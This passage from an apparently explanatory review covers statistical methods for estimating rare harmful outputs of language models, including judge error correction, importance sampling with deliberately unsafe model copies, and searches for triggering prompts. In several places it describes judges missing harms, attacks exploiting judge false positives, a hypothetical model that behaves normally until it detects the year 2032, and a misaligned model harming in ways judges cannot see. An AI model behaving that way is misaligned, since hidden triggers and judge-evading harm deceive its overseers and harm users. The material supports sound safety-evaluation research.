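
Rearranging gives q − f = (r − f)θ, so:

θ = (q − f) / (r − f)

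In the example, this is (0.00100899 − 0.001) / (0.9 − 0.001), or exactly one in 100,000. But a tester has only estimates of q and f, and the numerator is the difference between two nearly equal numbers.

The number of flags in a million answers has a standard deviation of about 32, and real hits contribute only nine. Even if the tester knew f exactly, about 38% of tests would produce fewer than 1,000 flags and therefore a negative estimate. Reducing the standard error to half the true rate would take about 50 million answers.

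The tester also has to measure r and f on answers that people have labelled. Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026), in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, give the variance of the corrected rate, which in this notation is:

[q(1 − q)/n + θ²r(1 − r)/m₁ + (1 − θ)²f(1 − f)/m₀] / (r − f)²

Here n is the number of answers in the main test, m₁ the number of labelled hits and m₀ the number of labelled harmless answers. For a rare event, the factor θ² makes the second term negligible, but the third term is barely reduced. The tester should therefore use most of the labelling budget for harmless answers.

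Suppose people label 10,000 harmless answers and the detector wrongly flags 10 of them. The 95% interval for the false-positive rate f is then 0.048% to 0.184%. With 1,009 flags in a million answers, the corrected rate could be anything from −0.09% to 0.06%, and the upper end is almost 60 times the true rate. Reducing this source of error to half the true rate would take about 50 million labelled harmless answers.

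Edwards and colleagues show the same problem in an HIV survey in East Africa. Of 225 pregnant participants, 12 (5.3%) had a positive rapid test. The correction lowers this estimate to 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points. About 80% of the variance comes from the false-positive rate, which was estimated from 32 people without HIV, one of whom tested positive.

The correction can also produce negative estimates when a model judges the outputs. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) applies it to film recommendations. The paper estimates the false-positive rate from three labels, and three of its four corrected rates are below zero.

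Some researchers replace negative estimates with zero, as *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) does. Such a zero means only that false positives could account for all the flags, so the upper end of the interval is more informative. That paper calculates its intervals with a bootstrap, which repeatedly redraws the data and the detector's error rates and recalculates the estimate. This works badly if the detector made no false positives on the labelled answers, because every redraw then sets f to zero. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, avoid this problem by adding one imaginary correct label and one imaginary wrong label to each count.

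### How accurate judging models are

Two papers compare judging models with human labels in enough detail to calculate both error rates. *Remembering More, Risking More* (2026) tests AI agents with and without a memory of earlier tasks, using Claude Sonnet 3.5 as the judge. *SARSteer* (2025) tests models that take spoken requests.

| Outputs | Hits flagged | Harmless outputs wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
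| Agents without memory (*Remembering More, Risking More*) | 79 of 83 (95%) | 35 of 772 (4.5%) |
| Agents with memory (*Remembering More, Risking More*) | 175 of 177 (99%) | 112 of 678 (16.5%) |
| Audio models (*SARSteer*) | 183 of 186 (98%) | 43 of 314 (13.7%) |

Both papers conclude that their reported rates of harm are upper bounds, because false positives far outnumber misses. Such a bound is nearly useless for a rare event, since a judge with a 4.5% false-positive rate would flag 45,000 of a million harmless answers.

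The false-positive rate depends on what the harmless answers look like. In the *SARSteer* audit, the judge flagged some safe answers because of their topic. A model that refuses in one short sentence may therefore trigger far fewer false positives than one that discusses the request before declining.

Reusing error rates measured on another model's answers is risky. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, had Gemma 4 31B mark the biology answers of two other models as right or wrong. The difference r − f, the denominator of the correction, was 0.18 for one model's answers and 0.53 for the other's. In one of Fiedler's comparisons, using the same error rates for both models made the less accurate one appear better with high confidence.

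Attacks cause further errors. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports attacks on four open models, after which people labeled 6,642 outputs that the StrongREJECT judge had flagged as harmful. They found only 1,437 of them harmful, or about 22%. The paper swaps the percentages for harmful and harmless outputs. Attacks that sample thousands of answers benefited most from the judge's mistakes, because each extra answer is another chance for a false positive.

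Four other judges did little better than chance on a balanced subset of these outputs. They would probably do better on ordinary outputs, because the subset contained only outputs that the first judge had flagged and so excluded the plain refusals it had correctly cleared.

Angell and colleagues used the same StrongREJECT judge in their test with 10,000 answers per request. The 22% figure doesn't transfer directly to their results, because they sent requests without attacks. But it is a reason to have people read the flagged answers, especially for requests with only one or two flags.

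### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference combines human labels on a random sample with the judge's labels on a much larger set, without estimating r and f separately. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) gives the formula for a model's failure rate, which in simpler notation is:

estimate = H + λ(J_all − J_sample)

H is the hit rate that people find in the sample, J_sample is the share of the sample that the judge flags, and J_all is the share it flags in the larger set. If the sample happens to contain a higher share of flagged answers than the larger set, the formula lowers the human estimate. The weight λ controls the size of the adjustment, and a version called PPI++ chooses λ to reduce the estimate's variance.

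The formula doesn't divide by r − f, so it is more stable when the judge is poor. In Fiedler's simulated comparisons between two models, the coverage of the PPI++ intervals stayed close to the intended 95% even with weak judges.

The adjustment helps little with rare events. In the example with one hit in 100,000, the best λ is about 0.009, and the adjustment reduces the variance by less than 1% compared with using the human labels alone. People would still have to label 100,000 randomly sampled answers, on average, to find one hit.

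The Rogan–Gladen correction has the same limitation. Lee and colleagues derive a condition for when a judge gives a more precise estimate than the same number of random human labels. A judge with 90% sensitivity meets it only if its false-positive rate is below about 70% of the true rate, or about seven false positives per million harmless answers in this example.

The two methods also rely on different assumptions. Lee and colleagues show that prediction-powered inference is biased if hits are more common in the labelled sample than in the full set, as happens when the tester deliberately adds known hits. The Rogan–Gladen correction still works in that case, as long as r and f stay the same.

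Another approach is to restrict the error rates to plausible values. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) reports that this reduces the variance when labels are scarce but adds a small bias. For a very rare event, the estimate could depend more on the restriction than on the data.

### Checking answers by hand

Human labels are more useful if the tester chooses which answers to label. Flagged answers are few and contain most of the hits, so people can check all of them and then check a random sample of the rest. The estimated rate is:

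(A + U × b/u) / N

A is the number of real hits among the flagged answers, U is the number of unflagged answers, u is the number of unflagged answers that people check, b is the number of hits they find in those u answers, and N is the total number of answers. This estimate doesn't use the detector's false-positive rate, because people remove the false positives.

In the example, people read the 1,009 flagged answers and confirm nine hits. Suppose they also check 3,000 unflagged answers and find no hits. The estimate is nine per million, close to the true ten. But by the rule of three, up to 0.1% of the unflagged answers could still be hits, which would be about 1,000 missed hits. Lowering that upper bound to ten would require checking about 300,000 unflagged answers and finding no hits.

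Finding a single hit among the 3,000 checked answers would raise the estimate from nine to 342 per million, because each checked answer represents 333 unflagged ones.

A tester can reduce this problem by checking more of the answers that look suspicious. Pinterest selects content for labelling with a probability that rises with its risk score and number of views, then weights each label by the inverse of that probability. Dobi and colleagues report that using risk scores put 6 to 11 times as many violations into samples of the same size. A small constant in the selection formula gives even the lowest-scoring content some chance of being selected, so the estimate does not systematically miss it.

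Relying too heavily on the scores makes the estimate less precise. In Dobi and colleagues' simulation, moderately favoring high-scoring items when sampling narrowed the interval by about 46%. With extreme favoring, a fifth of the sampled items were violations, but the interval was 2.9 times as wide as with moderate favoring because a few low-scoring items had very large weights.

Human checkers also make mistakes. In one of Pinterest's policy areas, a single reviewer's false-positive rate was 1.9 percentage points higher than that of a majority vote of three reviewers, so it was at least 1.9%. At that rate, one person reading the 1,000 false flags in the example would wrongly confirm about 19, twice the number of real hits, so a second person should independently check every confirmed hit.

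### Missed hits

Missed hits usually distort the rate less than false positives do. A detector that catches half of the hits understates their number by half, whereas false positives can inflate a low rate a hundredfold. But missed hits are much harder to measure, because they are scattered among a huge number of unflagged answers.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* labelled only flagged outputs because checking the rest would have cost too much. Its data therefore cannot show how many harmful outputs the judge missed. Adding more judges may not help, since the paper found that judges were sometimes wrong even when they agreed almost unanimously.

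Testers can measure sensitivity on a set of known hits, but those hits are often obvious. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) reports that judging models are better at recognising explicit harms such as violence than at recognising unsafe financial advice. Sensitivity measured on violent answers would therefore be too high for a test that includes unsafe financial advice.

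A fault elsewhere in the software can also hide hits that the judge detects. Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, studied a chatbot that takes food and drink orders. Its automated quality check passed all 100 conversations in one batch, but human reviewers found 23 distinct defects. In a larger set of 220 conversations, the judging model wrote notes about suspected bugs in 125. The quality check did not use those notes, because it failed a conversation only if the chatbot crashed, gave no response or broke a fixed rule.

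If a check never flags anything, even real hits, no formula can recover the rate from its results. Its sensitivity is zero, and the Rogan–Gladen correction becomes zero divided by zero. Testers can find this kind of fault by sending known hits through the whole system, including the software that records the result.

### Errors in text matching

Searching an index for copied text also produces false positives and misses. Whether a match is a false positive depends on the target event. If the event is copying from a particular novel, the tester has to remove matches to common phrases and to quotations that appear elsewhere.

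The minimum match length strongly affects the count. *Mimir* (2026), a report on a small language model, describes a search for copied text from 141 million training documents. When researchers prompted the model with openings from those documents, its outputs shared some text with 67,366 of them, but only 847 had a match of at least 50 tokens.

Combining many short matches can make copying look more extensive than it is. Cooper points out that *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* reports coverage of 20% to 51% for 24 book-model pairs in which the model never copied more than 20 consecutive words from the excerpt it was asked to write. The method counted every place a five-word phrase appeared in the book, even if the model produced the phrase only once.

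*Detectable Only Where It Is Confounded* (2026) explains that a curly quotation mark or a moved line break is enough to prevent an exact match in an index of training data. The index for the OLMo 2 models also omits the data from a late stage of training.

A search that fails for technical reasons can also look like a true zero. The researchers therefore start every batch by searching for a phrase they know is in the index, "It is a truth universally acknowledged", and stop if the search doesn't find it.

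Even a search that allows small differences misses some copies. Cooper and colleagues found clear copies that exceeded their five-edit limit only because of punctuation and formatting. *SoftMatcha 2* (2026) describes a search tool that accepts similar words and often finds matches where exact search finds none. Similar wording doesn't prove copying, so a tester should check these matches before counting them as copies.

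The best detection settings depend on the claim. *Extracting books from production language models* (2026) counts only long, nearly exact passages and accepts that it will miss some real copies, which is sensible for showing that a model copies at least a certain amount. A developer who wants to show that copying is rare needs a more sensitive search, because a strict one could miss most of the copies, and needs to check the matches by hand.

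## Estimating rare outputs for a fixed prompt

Plain sampling needs about 100/p answers to estimate an output's probability p with a relative error of 10%. If p is one in a million, that means 100 million answers to one prompt, of which only about 100 contain the output. A tester who can run a modified copy of the model can sometimes reach the same accuracy with a few thousand answers by drawing them from a distribution in which the output is common and then correcting for the difference.

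### Importance sampling

Statisticians call this method importance sampling. Its proposal is the distribution that the answers are sampled from. For a language model, the proposal is usually a version of the same model that researchers have changed to make the behaviour they want to measure more likely.

Let P(y) be the probability that the original model gives the answer y, and Q(y) the probability that the proposal gives it. The elicitation probability p is the sum of P(y) over every answer that counts as a hit. Multiplying and dividing each term by Q(y) changes nothing:

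p = Σ P(y) = Σ Q(y) × P(y) / Q(y)

The last expression is the average result of drawing answers from the proposal, counting each hit as P(y)/Q(y) and every other answer as zero. The ratio P(y)/Q(y) is the answer's weight, w(y). The tester therefore does the following:

1. Draw N answers from the proposal.
2. Run the detector on each answer.
3. Score each hit under both models by teacher forcing, and divide the two probabilities to get its weight.
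4. Add up the weights of the hits and divide by N.

Suppose the original model produces the target event in two ways, A with probability 6 × 10⁻⁷ and B with probability 4 × 10⁻⁷, for a total of one in a million. The proposal produces A 12% of the time and B 8% of the time. Both have a weight of 5 × 10⁻⁶, because the proposal makes each 200,000 times as likely. In 1,000 draws the tester sees about 200 hits, which gives an estimate of 200 × 5 × 10⁻⁶ / 1,000, or one in a million, the correct answer.

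The estimate is right on average as long as the proposal can produce every hit that the original model can. Top-k or top-p sampling from the proposal can break this condition by giving some of those hits zero probability. The weights must also be calculated from each model's actual decoding policy, including the temperature.

### What determines the error

An estimate that is right on average can still be far off in a single run. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, split the variance into two parts. In simpler notation, the relative error of an estimate from N draws satisfies:

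(relative error)² = (1/N) × [(1 − h)/h + D/h]

h is the proposal's hit rate, so the term (1 − h)/h is large when the proposal rarely produces a hit. D, the chi-square divergence, measures how uneven the weights are. Each possible hit makes up some share of all hits under the original model and some share under the proposal. D is the average squared difference between 1 and the ratio of the first share to the second, taken over the proposal's hits.

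For a relative error of 10%, N has to be 100 times the expression in square brackets. These are the results for an event with a probability of one in a million:

| Source of the answers | Hit rate (h) | Unevenness (D) | Answers needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.0001% | 0 | 100 million |
| Proposal with even weights | 20% | 0 | 400 |
| Proposal with uneven weights | 20% | 5 | 2,900 |
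| Proposal with a stronger shift | 90% | 50 | 5,600 |

The unevenness, D, can easily reach 5. This happens, for example, when the original model produces the event in two equally likely ways but only 4.4% of the proposal's hits occur in one of those ways. The last row is a hypothetical case in which a stronger shift produces more hits but a worse estimate. Angell and colleagues describe this trade-off in their experiments, where a stronger shift produced more harmful answers but also a larger mismatch with the original model.

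The best proposal would produce only hits and keep their relative probabilities unchanged. Every weight would then equal p, so a single draw would give the exact answer. Nobody can build it directly, because that requires knowing p.

### Harmful answers from chat models

Angell and colleagues tested importance sampling on the five chat models and 313 harmful requests from their 10,000-sample experiment. They drew 1,000 answers to each request from a shifted version of the model and compared the results with the 10,000 plain answers. Importance sampling matched the plain estimates with 10 to 20 times fewer answers. With 500 answers, it could estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000, while the same number of plain answers would have a 5% chance of including even one hit.

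The comparison provides little evidence about rarer events, because a plain sample of 10,000 answers usually contains none of them. Angell and colleagues left out requests whose plain sample had no hits, so the remaining reference values are too high for the rarest events. For example, a request with a true probability of one in 100,000 is included only if its sample contains a hit, and its reference value is then at least ten times too high.

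Some of the estimates are far too low to check by sampling answers directly from the model. For one request to Microsoft's Phi-4, the estimated probability of a harmful answer is 5 × 10⁻¹², so it would take 200 billion such samples on average to see one. The estimate may be correct, but it relies entirely on the proposal having covered the ways Phi-4 could give a harmful answer.

They also tested ordinary questions that might lead a model to flatter the user or invent facts, with 20 questions for each behaviour. One asked about the mating habits of the Pacific tree octopus, which does not exist. Importance sampling was at least as accurate as plain sampling at every sample size. It helped more with flattery, which was rarer in these tests than invented facts.

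### Events with a known probability

Yang and colleagues chose 319 events whose probabilities they could measure independently. In most of them, a particular token appears somewhere in an answer of 10 to 50 tokens. They used two small models, GPT-2 Small (about 120 million parameters) and Gemma 2 (about 2.6 billion).

To measure such a probability, they generated about a million ordinary answers. For each answer, they added up the probability that the model gave the token at each step, stopping if the token appeared. The average of these sums is an unbiased estimate of the probability that the token appears in an answer. For a token with a probability of 4 × 10⁻⁹, the estimate had a standard error of 0.74%, even though a million answers would almost certainly not contain the token. This method makes importance sampling unnecessary for single tokens and provides reliable reference values for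 testing other methods.

Yang and colleagues trained a separate proposal for each event. They then counted how many answers each method needed for 95% of its estimates to be within a factor of ten of the true value. Plain sampling needs about 3/p answers, the same number as in the rule of three, because it fails mainly when it finds no hits.

For events with probabilities between 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻⁷ in 50-token answers, plain sampling needed about 92 million answers on average, and importance sampling needed about 1,100. Including the time to train the proposal, importance sampling took about 37 minutes on average on one graphics processor, compared with 25 days for plain sampling. For events in this range, it was on average more than 800 times faster overall at every answer length and accuracy target reported.

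Estimating a probability to within a factor of ten is a loose target, but it is enough to distinguish an event that happens daily from one that happens once a decade. If an event has a probability of 10⁻⁸ per answer and a service gives 2.5 billion answers a day, the event happens 25 times a day on average, and an estimate that meets the target could be anywhere from 2.5 to 250.

The savings were much smaller for events that combine several words, and they disappeared for common ones. These results are for 10-token answers from GPT-2 Small, with the same factor-of-ten target:

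| Words that must appear | Probability | Plain answers needed | Draws from the proposal needed | Saving with training included |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "the", "was", "and", in order | 2.6 × 10⁻³ | 1,156 | 96 | 0.02 times |
| "the", "was", "village", in any order | 8.1 × 10⁻⁵ | 37,162 | 640 | 0.6 times |
| "the", "was", "connect", in any order | 3.7 × 10⁻⁶ | 804,821 | 4,096 | 11 times |
| "the", "was", "connect", in order | 1.3 × 10⁻⁶ | 2,402,465 | 1,152 | 35 times |

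A saving below 1 means that plain sampling was more efficient. The last two rows use the same words, and the any-order event is about three times as common, yet it needed more than three times as many draws from the proposal because the words can appear in six orders and the proposal has to cover all of them. Forbidden content is probably more like the any-order event than a single token, since a model can give the same instructions in many ways. The 800-fold saving is therefore a poor estimate of what a tester would save on harmful answers.

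### Chains of edited answers

In *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026) use Markov chain sampling to reach rare answers without a shifted model. The method changes one answer step by step. At each step, the program cuts the current answer at a random point and has the original model write a new ending. It then scores the new version by how close it is to the behaviour of interest. If the new version scores at least as high as the current one, the program keeps it. If the score falls by d, the program keeps the new version with probability e^(−bd), where b sets how strongly the program prefers higher scores. With b = 0.5, a version that scores 2 points lower has a 37% chance of being kept.

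After many steps, the chain produces each answer with a probability proportional to P(y) × e^(bs). To undo the preference, the tester weights each answer by e^(−bs) times a constant. The original model's probability P(y) cancels out, so the tester doesn't need it to compute the weight. The constant is unknown, but the tester can estimate it by comparing chains with different values of b, a standard method from computational chemistry.

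Dorman and colleagues tried this on TinyStories-8M, an 8-million-parameter model trained on children's stories. They wanted to know how often it writes text that a formula based on word and sentence length rates as very hard to read. Using about 400 million tokens, the chains reached scores that never appeared in a plain sample of similar size. Many of these outputs were not sophisticated prose. In one, a character's name turned into the syllable "ru" repeated dozens of times, which the formula treats as a very long word.

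They had no independent reference for the rarest scores. Some of the estimates for these scores changed by almost their full value when they doubled the length of the chains. They conclude that these estimates are probably of the right order of magnitude.

Yang and colleagues tested the method on five of their token events with GPT-2 Small, using a score based on the model's probability for the target token. They allowed the chains 1.38 times as much compute as their own method.

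| Target token | True probability | Estimate from Yang and colleagues' method | Estimate from Markov chains |
|---|---|---|---|
| mere | 6.2 × 10⁻⁴ | 6.2 × 10⁻⁴ | 6.0 × 10⁻⁴ |
| atten | 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ | 7.5 × 10⁻⁶ | 7.4 × 10⁻⁶ |
| iminary | 1.8 × 10⁻⁶ | 2.4 × 10⁻⁶ | 0 |
| sembly | 1.2 × 10⁻⁷ | 9.4 × 10⁻⁸ | 0 |
| soDeliveryDate | 1.4 × 10⁻⁸ | 1.3 × 10⁻⁸ | 0 |

The chains found no hits for the three events with probabilities below about 10⁻⁵. Yang and colleagues warn that this can happen even when the chains pass the usual convergence check. The check tests whether several chains agree, and they also agree when all of them have missed the event.

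The result may reflect the settings more than the method. For "atten", the chains produced hits only about six times as often as plain sampling would, so the preference for high scores was weak. Yang and colleagues used the same range of preference strengths for every event and did not tune it. With a stronger preference, the chains might have found the rarer tokens, but they could also have become trapped near a few high-scoring answers.

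### Copying promising beginnings

Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, also draw every token from the original model. Their program generates many answers at once and pauses at regular intervals to sort the unfinished ones into groups by how likely they seem to lead to the event. It copies some of the promising ones, drops some of the others, and adjusts the weights so that each group's total weight stays the same. If it replaces an unfinished answer of weight 0.01 with ten copies, each copy gets a weight of 0.001. The final estimate is the total weight of the finished answers that are hits. This estimate is right on average however the program sorts the answers, but poor sorting makes it less precise.

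In the paper, a separate group tested Angell and colleagues' method alongside the new one by estimating how often a small story-writing model produces a toxic story from one prompt. A plain sample of about a million answers gave a rate of 1.24 × 10⁻⁵. The researchers then ran each method with 40 random seeds, using 14,336 answers per run. Angell and colleagues' method gave 1.67 × 10⁻⁵ on average, and the best versions of the new method gave between 1.2 × 10⁻⁵ and 1.3 × 10⁻⁵.

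These averages don't establish which method is more accurate, because the reference value comes from only 13 hits. Its 95% interval runs from about 0.7 × 10⁻⁵ to 2.1 × 10⁻⁵, which includes all the averages.

The spread between runs is more informative. The best version of the new method had about half the variance of plain sampling with the same number of answers. By the same calculation, Angell and colleagues' method had about 1.6 times the variance of plain sampling. It was still more useful in one respect, because it returned zero in only about 11% of runs, while plain sampling would have done so in 84%.

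Liu and colleagues also tested harmful requests on Llama 3.1 8B. On one set of disinformation requests, they estimated by plain sampling that the model gave harmful answers 2.6% of the time, but the proposal for Angell and colleagues' method produced them only 2.3% of the time. A proposal is meant to produce harmful answers more often than the original model, so this one was probably badly chosen. The result still suggests that the 10-to-20-fold saving is hard to reproduce without choosing the proposal carefully.

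A risk of copying is that most of the final answers may come from the same few beginnings. Yang and colleagues saw this when they tried a related method, twisted sequential Monte Carlo, on ten token events. On average, the method was slightly less efficient than plain sampling.

### How an estimate can be confidently wrong

A proposal can produce many hits and still miss a major way the event happens. In the earlier example, the original model produces A with probability 6 × 10⁻⁷ and B with probability 4 × 10⁻⁷. Suppose a different proposal produces B 20% of the time but A only once in 100,000 answers. In 1,000 draws, A has a 99% chance of never appearing. If so, the tester sees about 200 hits, all B with weight 2 × 10⁻⁶, and estimates the event's probability as about 4 × 10⁻⁷, which is 60% too low.

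In the other 1% of runs, A appears with a weight of 0.06 and raises the estimate to about 6 × 10⁻⁵, or 60 times the true value. The average over all runs is still correct, but a tester who does only one run will almost always get an estimate that is too low, which makes the model look safer than it is.

The usual warning sign doesn't appear in this case. Testers commonly monitor the effective sample size, which *Bayesian Update with Importance Sampling* (2020) defines in terms of the squares of the weights. Applied to the hits, it is:

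effective sample size = (Σw)² / Σw²

The effective sample size equals the number of hits if all the weights are equal, and is close to 1 if one weight is much larger than the rest. The relative error should be about one divided by the square root of the effective sample size. Here the 200 hits have equal weights, so the effective sample size is 200 and the error appears to be about 7%. But the true unevenness D is about 7,200, and a reliable estimate with a 10% error would take 3.6 million draws. The tester can't detect this from the 1,000 draws, because the large weight belongs to an answer that the tester has not seen.

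Yang and colleagues use the effective sample size to guide training, but they likewise warn that it cannot guarantee that the proposal covers every way the event can happen. Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, prove that the number of draws needed grows exponentially with a measure of how far the proposal is from the original distribution within the event. They also warn against using the variance of the observed results to decide when to stop.

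The story-writing test by Liu and colleagues appears to contain a real example of effective sample size understating the error. Angell and colleagues' method had an effective sample size of 747, which suggests an error of about 4%, but the standard deviation of its estimates between runs was more than twice their average.

Liu and colleagues also tested Angell and colleagues' method on a broader event than its proposal was built for. On a second prompt, where a story counted as toxic if it scored at least 5, the method's estimate was within about 3% of the reference value. They then lowered the minimum score to 3 and reused the same answers. The reference value rose from 4.4 × 10⁻⁵ to 2.9 × 10⁻⁴, but the estimate rose only to 1.2 × 10⁻⁴, which is 58% too low. The proposal had learned to produce extremely toxic stories and rarely wrote the milder ones that now counted. Liu and colleagues'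 own method stayed within about 14% because its answers came from the original model. A developer who changes the definition of harmful content therefore needs a new proposal and can't just rescore the old answers.

A run with no hits is even harder to interpret, because the rule of three gives an upper bound only on the proposal's hit rate. The original model's rate could be higher, because the proposal may rarely or never produce the hits that the original model would.

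A tester can guard against missed routes in several ways, but none is complete. Repeating the estimate with proposals built from different examples may expose a disagreement, but all the proposals could miss the same route. Drawing part of the sample from the original model gives a firm but weak upper limit. If 5,000 answers from the original model contain no hits from a route that the proposal missed, that route could still have a probability of up to 6 × 10⁻⁴.

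The hits also provide a lower bound that holds regardless of the proposal's quality. The tester can compute the exact probability of each distinct hit under the original model and add these probabilities up. This bound can be useful for short answers, but it is usually tiny for long ones because the model spreads its probability over too many wordings.

### Access, judges and long answers

Importance sampling with a shifted model requires access to the weights, so outsiders can use it only on open models. Developers can use it on their own models, but the shifted model is deliberately an unsafe version of the original, so they need to secure it. The basic form of the Markov chain method uses only the model's answers, but the tester must be able to supply the beginning of an answer and have the model continue it, which not every service allows.

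All of these methods estimate how often the detector flags an answer, so its errors affect their estimates. Importance sampling can also magnify a false positive. Suppose the original model gives a certain refusal 50% of the time and the proposal gives it 5% of the time, so the refusal has a weight of 10. If the detector wrongly flags it once in 1,000 draws, that adds 0.01 to the estimate, which is 10,000 times the true value for a one-in-a-million event. People can catch these errors by reading all of the flagged answers, or at least those with the largest weights. This takes fairly little work because there are hundreds of flagged answers to read, rather than millions of answers to search.

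Missed hits are harder to correct. Angell and colleagues point out that a misaligned model, if capable enough, could behave harmfully in ways the judge doesn't notice. The estimate would then be too low no matter how good the proposal was.

Weights become more uneven as answers get longer, because each weight is the product of one ratio per token and small differences between the models compound. If each token's ratio varies independently and contributes an unevenness of 0.01, the total unevenness for L tokens is 1.01^L − 1. With a hit rate of 20%, reaching a 10% error then takes about 720 draws for 50-token answers and about 72,000 for 500-token answers. For 5,000 tokens it would take around 10²⁴, far more than plain sampling needs for a one-in-a-million event. A good proposal would keep the differences smaller than this, but Yang and colleagues tested nothing longer than 50 tokens.

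Reasoning models make this problem worse because they write out long working before they answer. Even if the judge reads only the final answer, the weight has to include every token of the working, because computing the probability of the answer alone would require summing over all the working that could lead to it. Angell and colleagues give the formula for this case but tested only non-reasoning models.

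Angell and colleagues also give a formula for conversations, which multiplies the weights of all the model's replies. The user's messages cancel in the ratio as long as the same kind of user talks to both models. The tester still needs a simulated user to write those messages, so the result is the probability of harm with that simulated user. They have not tested this extension either.

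## Estimating how often random prompts trigger a rare output

At temperature 0, a model's output varies only with the prompt. Wu and Hilton, of the Alignment Research Center (ARC), an AI safety organisation, use "low probability estimation" to mean estimating how often random prompts produce a rare output.

The tester specifies a distribution of prompts, D, and a target token, t. If M(x) is the token that the model ranks first after prompt x, the quantity to estimate is:

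P(M(x) = t), where x is drawn from D

Wu and Hilton count only the first token of the output. Their artificial prompt distributions pick the token at each position independently. Besides the hexadecimal strings, the prompts include random English words and text that begins with "He screamed:" or "She screamed:" and continues with capital letters and punctuation.

An event that is rare in testing can become common after release if the prompts change or an attacker chooses them. *Low probability estimation* (Hilton, 2025) gives the example of a model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032. A tester could make the prompt distribution broad enough to include clues that it is 2032, but those clues might be so rare that plain sampling never finds one.

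### Searching for triggering prompts

Wu and Hilton's first two methods apply importance sampling to prompts instead of answers. They draw prompts from a proposal distribution that gives more probability to those likely to trigger the target token.

Independent Token Gradient Importance Sampling (ITGIS) changes the probabilities at each position separately. If p_i(v) is the original probability of token v at position i, the proposal uses:

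q_i(v) ∝ p_i(v) × exp(s_i(v) / T)

The score s_i(v) estimates how much the target token's logit would rise if token v were at position i. The method calculates it from the model's gradients, averaged over many prompts. T sets how strongly the proposal shifts toward high-scoring tokens. Small shifts multiply across positions, so if the proposal doubles the probability of a helpful token at each of 20 positions, a prompt with all 20 becomes about a million times as likely.

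ITGIS works poorly when tokens matter in combination, such as when the target token ranks first only if the last two prompt tokens are the same. Metropolis–Hastings Importance Sampling (MHIS) therefore scores the whole prompt by the target token's logit. It explores prompts with a Markov chain that replaces one token at a time, using gradients to suggest replacements.

Both methods have to find at least one prompt that triggers the target. If they find none, they return an estimate of zero.

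### Extrapolating from activations

A model's activations are the numbers it computes internally on the way to an answer. In the last step, it multiplies a list of activations by a fixed matrix to get the logits. Quadratic logit decomposition (QLD) uses the activations from ordinary prompts to estimate how often the target would win, even if it never won in the sample:

1. Run the model on n random prompts and record the final activations for each.
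2. Rescale the activations so that they all have the same variance and no correlation with each other. Statisticians call this whitening.
3. Choose one direction in the rescaled space, and split each prompt's activations into a part a along that direction and a remainder b.
4. Combine every a with every b, which turns n real samples into n² synthetic ones.
5. Calculate the share of synthetic samples in which the target token has the highest logit.

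With 65,536 prompts, this gives about 4.3 billion synthetic samples. For each b, the program finds the range of a for which the target wins, then counts the values in a sorted list that fall in that range, so it doesn't need to check the samples one by one.

Suppose the model outputs the target only when a and b both take unusual values, each of which occurs once in 10,000 prompts. A sample of 65,536 prompts contains about six or seven of each, but has less than a 0.1% chance of containing both in the same prompt. The 4.3 billion synthetic samples contain about 43 such pairs, which gives an estimate of 10⁻⁸.

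That answer is correct only if a and b are independent. Whitening removes the correlation between them but doesn't guarantee independence. If b is large whenever a is far from zero in either direction, they can have zero correlation even though one depends on the other. In the example, the true probability is 10⁻⁴, or 10,000 times the estimate, if the two unusual values always occur together, and zero if they never do.

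The method also gains little if the event depends on a alone, because recombining the samples doesn't create new values of a. Wu and Hilton therefore tried several directions and settled on the direction of the shortest whitened vector that makes the model output the target.

### The first comparison

Wu and Hilton tested the methods on three small transformers, with one, two and four layers, and eight prompt distributions. For each distribution, they picked 256 target tokens at random from those with true rates between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵, though the hexadecimal prompts had too few such tokens on two of the models. To measure the true rates, they ran each model on about 4.3 billion (2³²) prompts.

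Each method had a compute budget equivalent to running the model on 2¹⁶ (65,536) prompts. With that many prompts, plain sampling has a 48% chance of finding the output at least once if its rate is 10⁻⁵, but only a 0.7% chance if its rate is 10⁻⁷.

Both search methods beat QLD, which beat a simple baseline that fits a normal distribution to the gap between the target's logit and the highest logit. That baseline was barely better than guessing the same constant for every token. ITGIS did better on the smaller models and MHIS on the larger ones, probably because larger models respond more to combinations of tokens.

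The reference rates are least reliable for the rarest tokens. A token with a true rate of 10⁻⁹ appears on average about four times in 4.3 billion prompts, so its measured rate has a standard error of 48%. Choosing tokens by their measured rates also favours those that happened to appear more often than their true rates predict, so some reference values near 10⁻⁹ are probably too high.

### When no search can find a trigger

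ARC's *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models* argues that extrapolation is still worth developing because search can be impossible in principle. Its example is a model that outputs the SHA-256 hash of its input. SHA-256 is a cryptographic function that turns any input into 256 bits, and nobody knows a practical way to find an input that produces a chosen output. But treating each bit as a coin flip gives an easy estimate of that output's probability, 2⁻²⁵⁶, or about 10⁻⁷⁷.

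The example shows that we can make a reasonable estimate without finding a prompt that triggers the output. But the estimate is right only as an average over outputs. If D contains 2¹⁰⁰ prompts, they can produce at most 2¹⁰⁰ of the 2²⁵⁶ possible outputs, so almost every output has a true probability of zero. A developer worried about one particular output still wouldn't know whether any prompt produces it.

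QLD has another weakness in such cases because it uses only activations from ordinary prompts. If a trigger activates a mechanism that is inactive on all of those prompts, the sample may contain no trace of it. A method that analyses the weights directly could avoid this problem.

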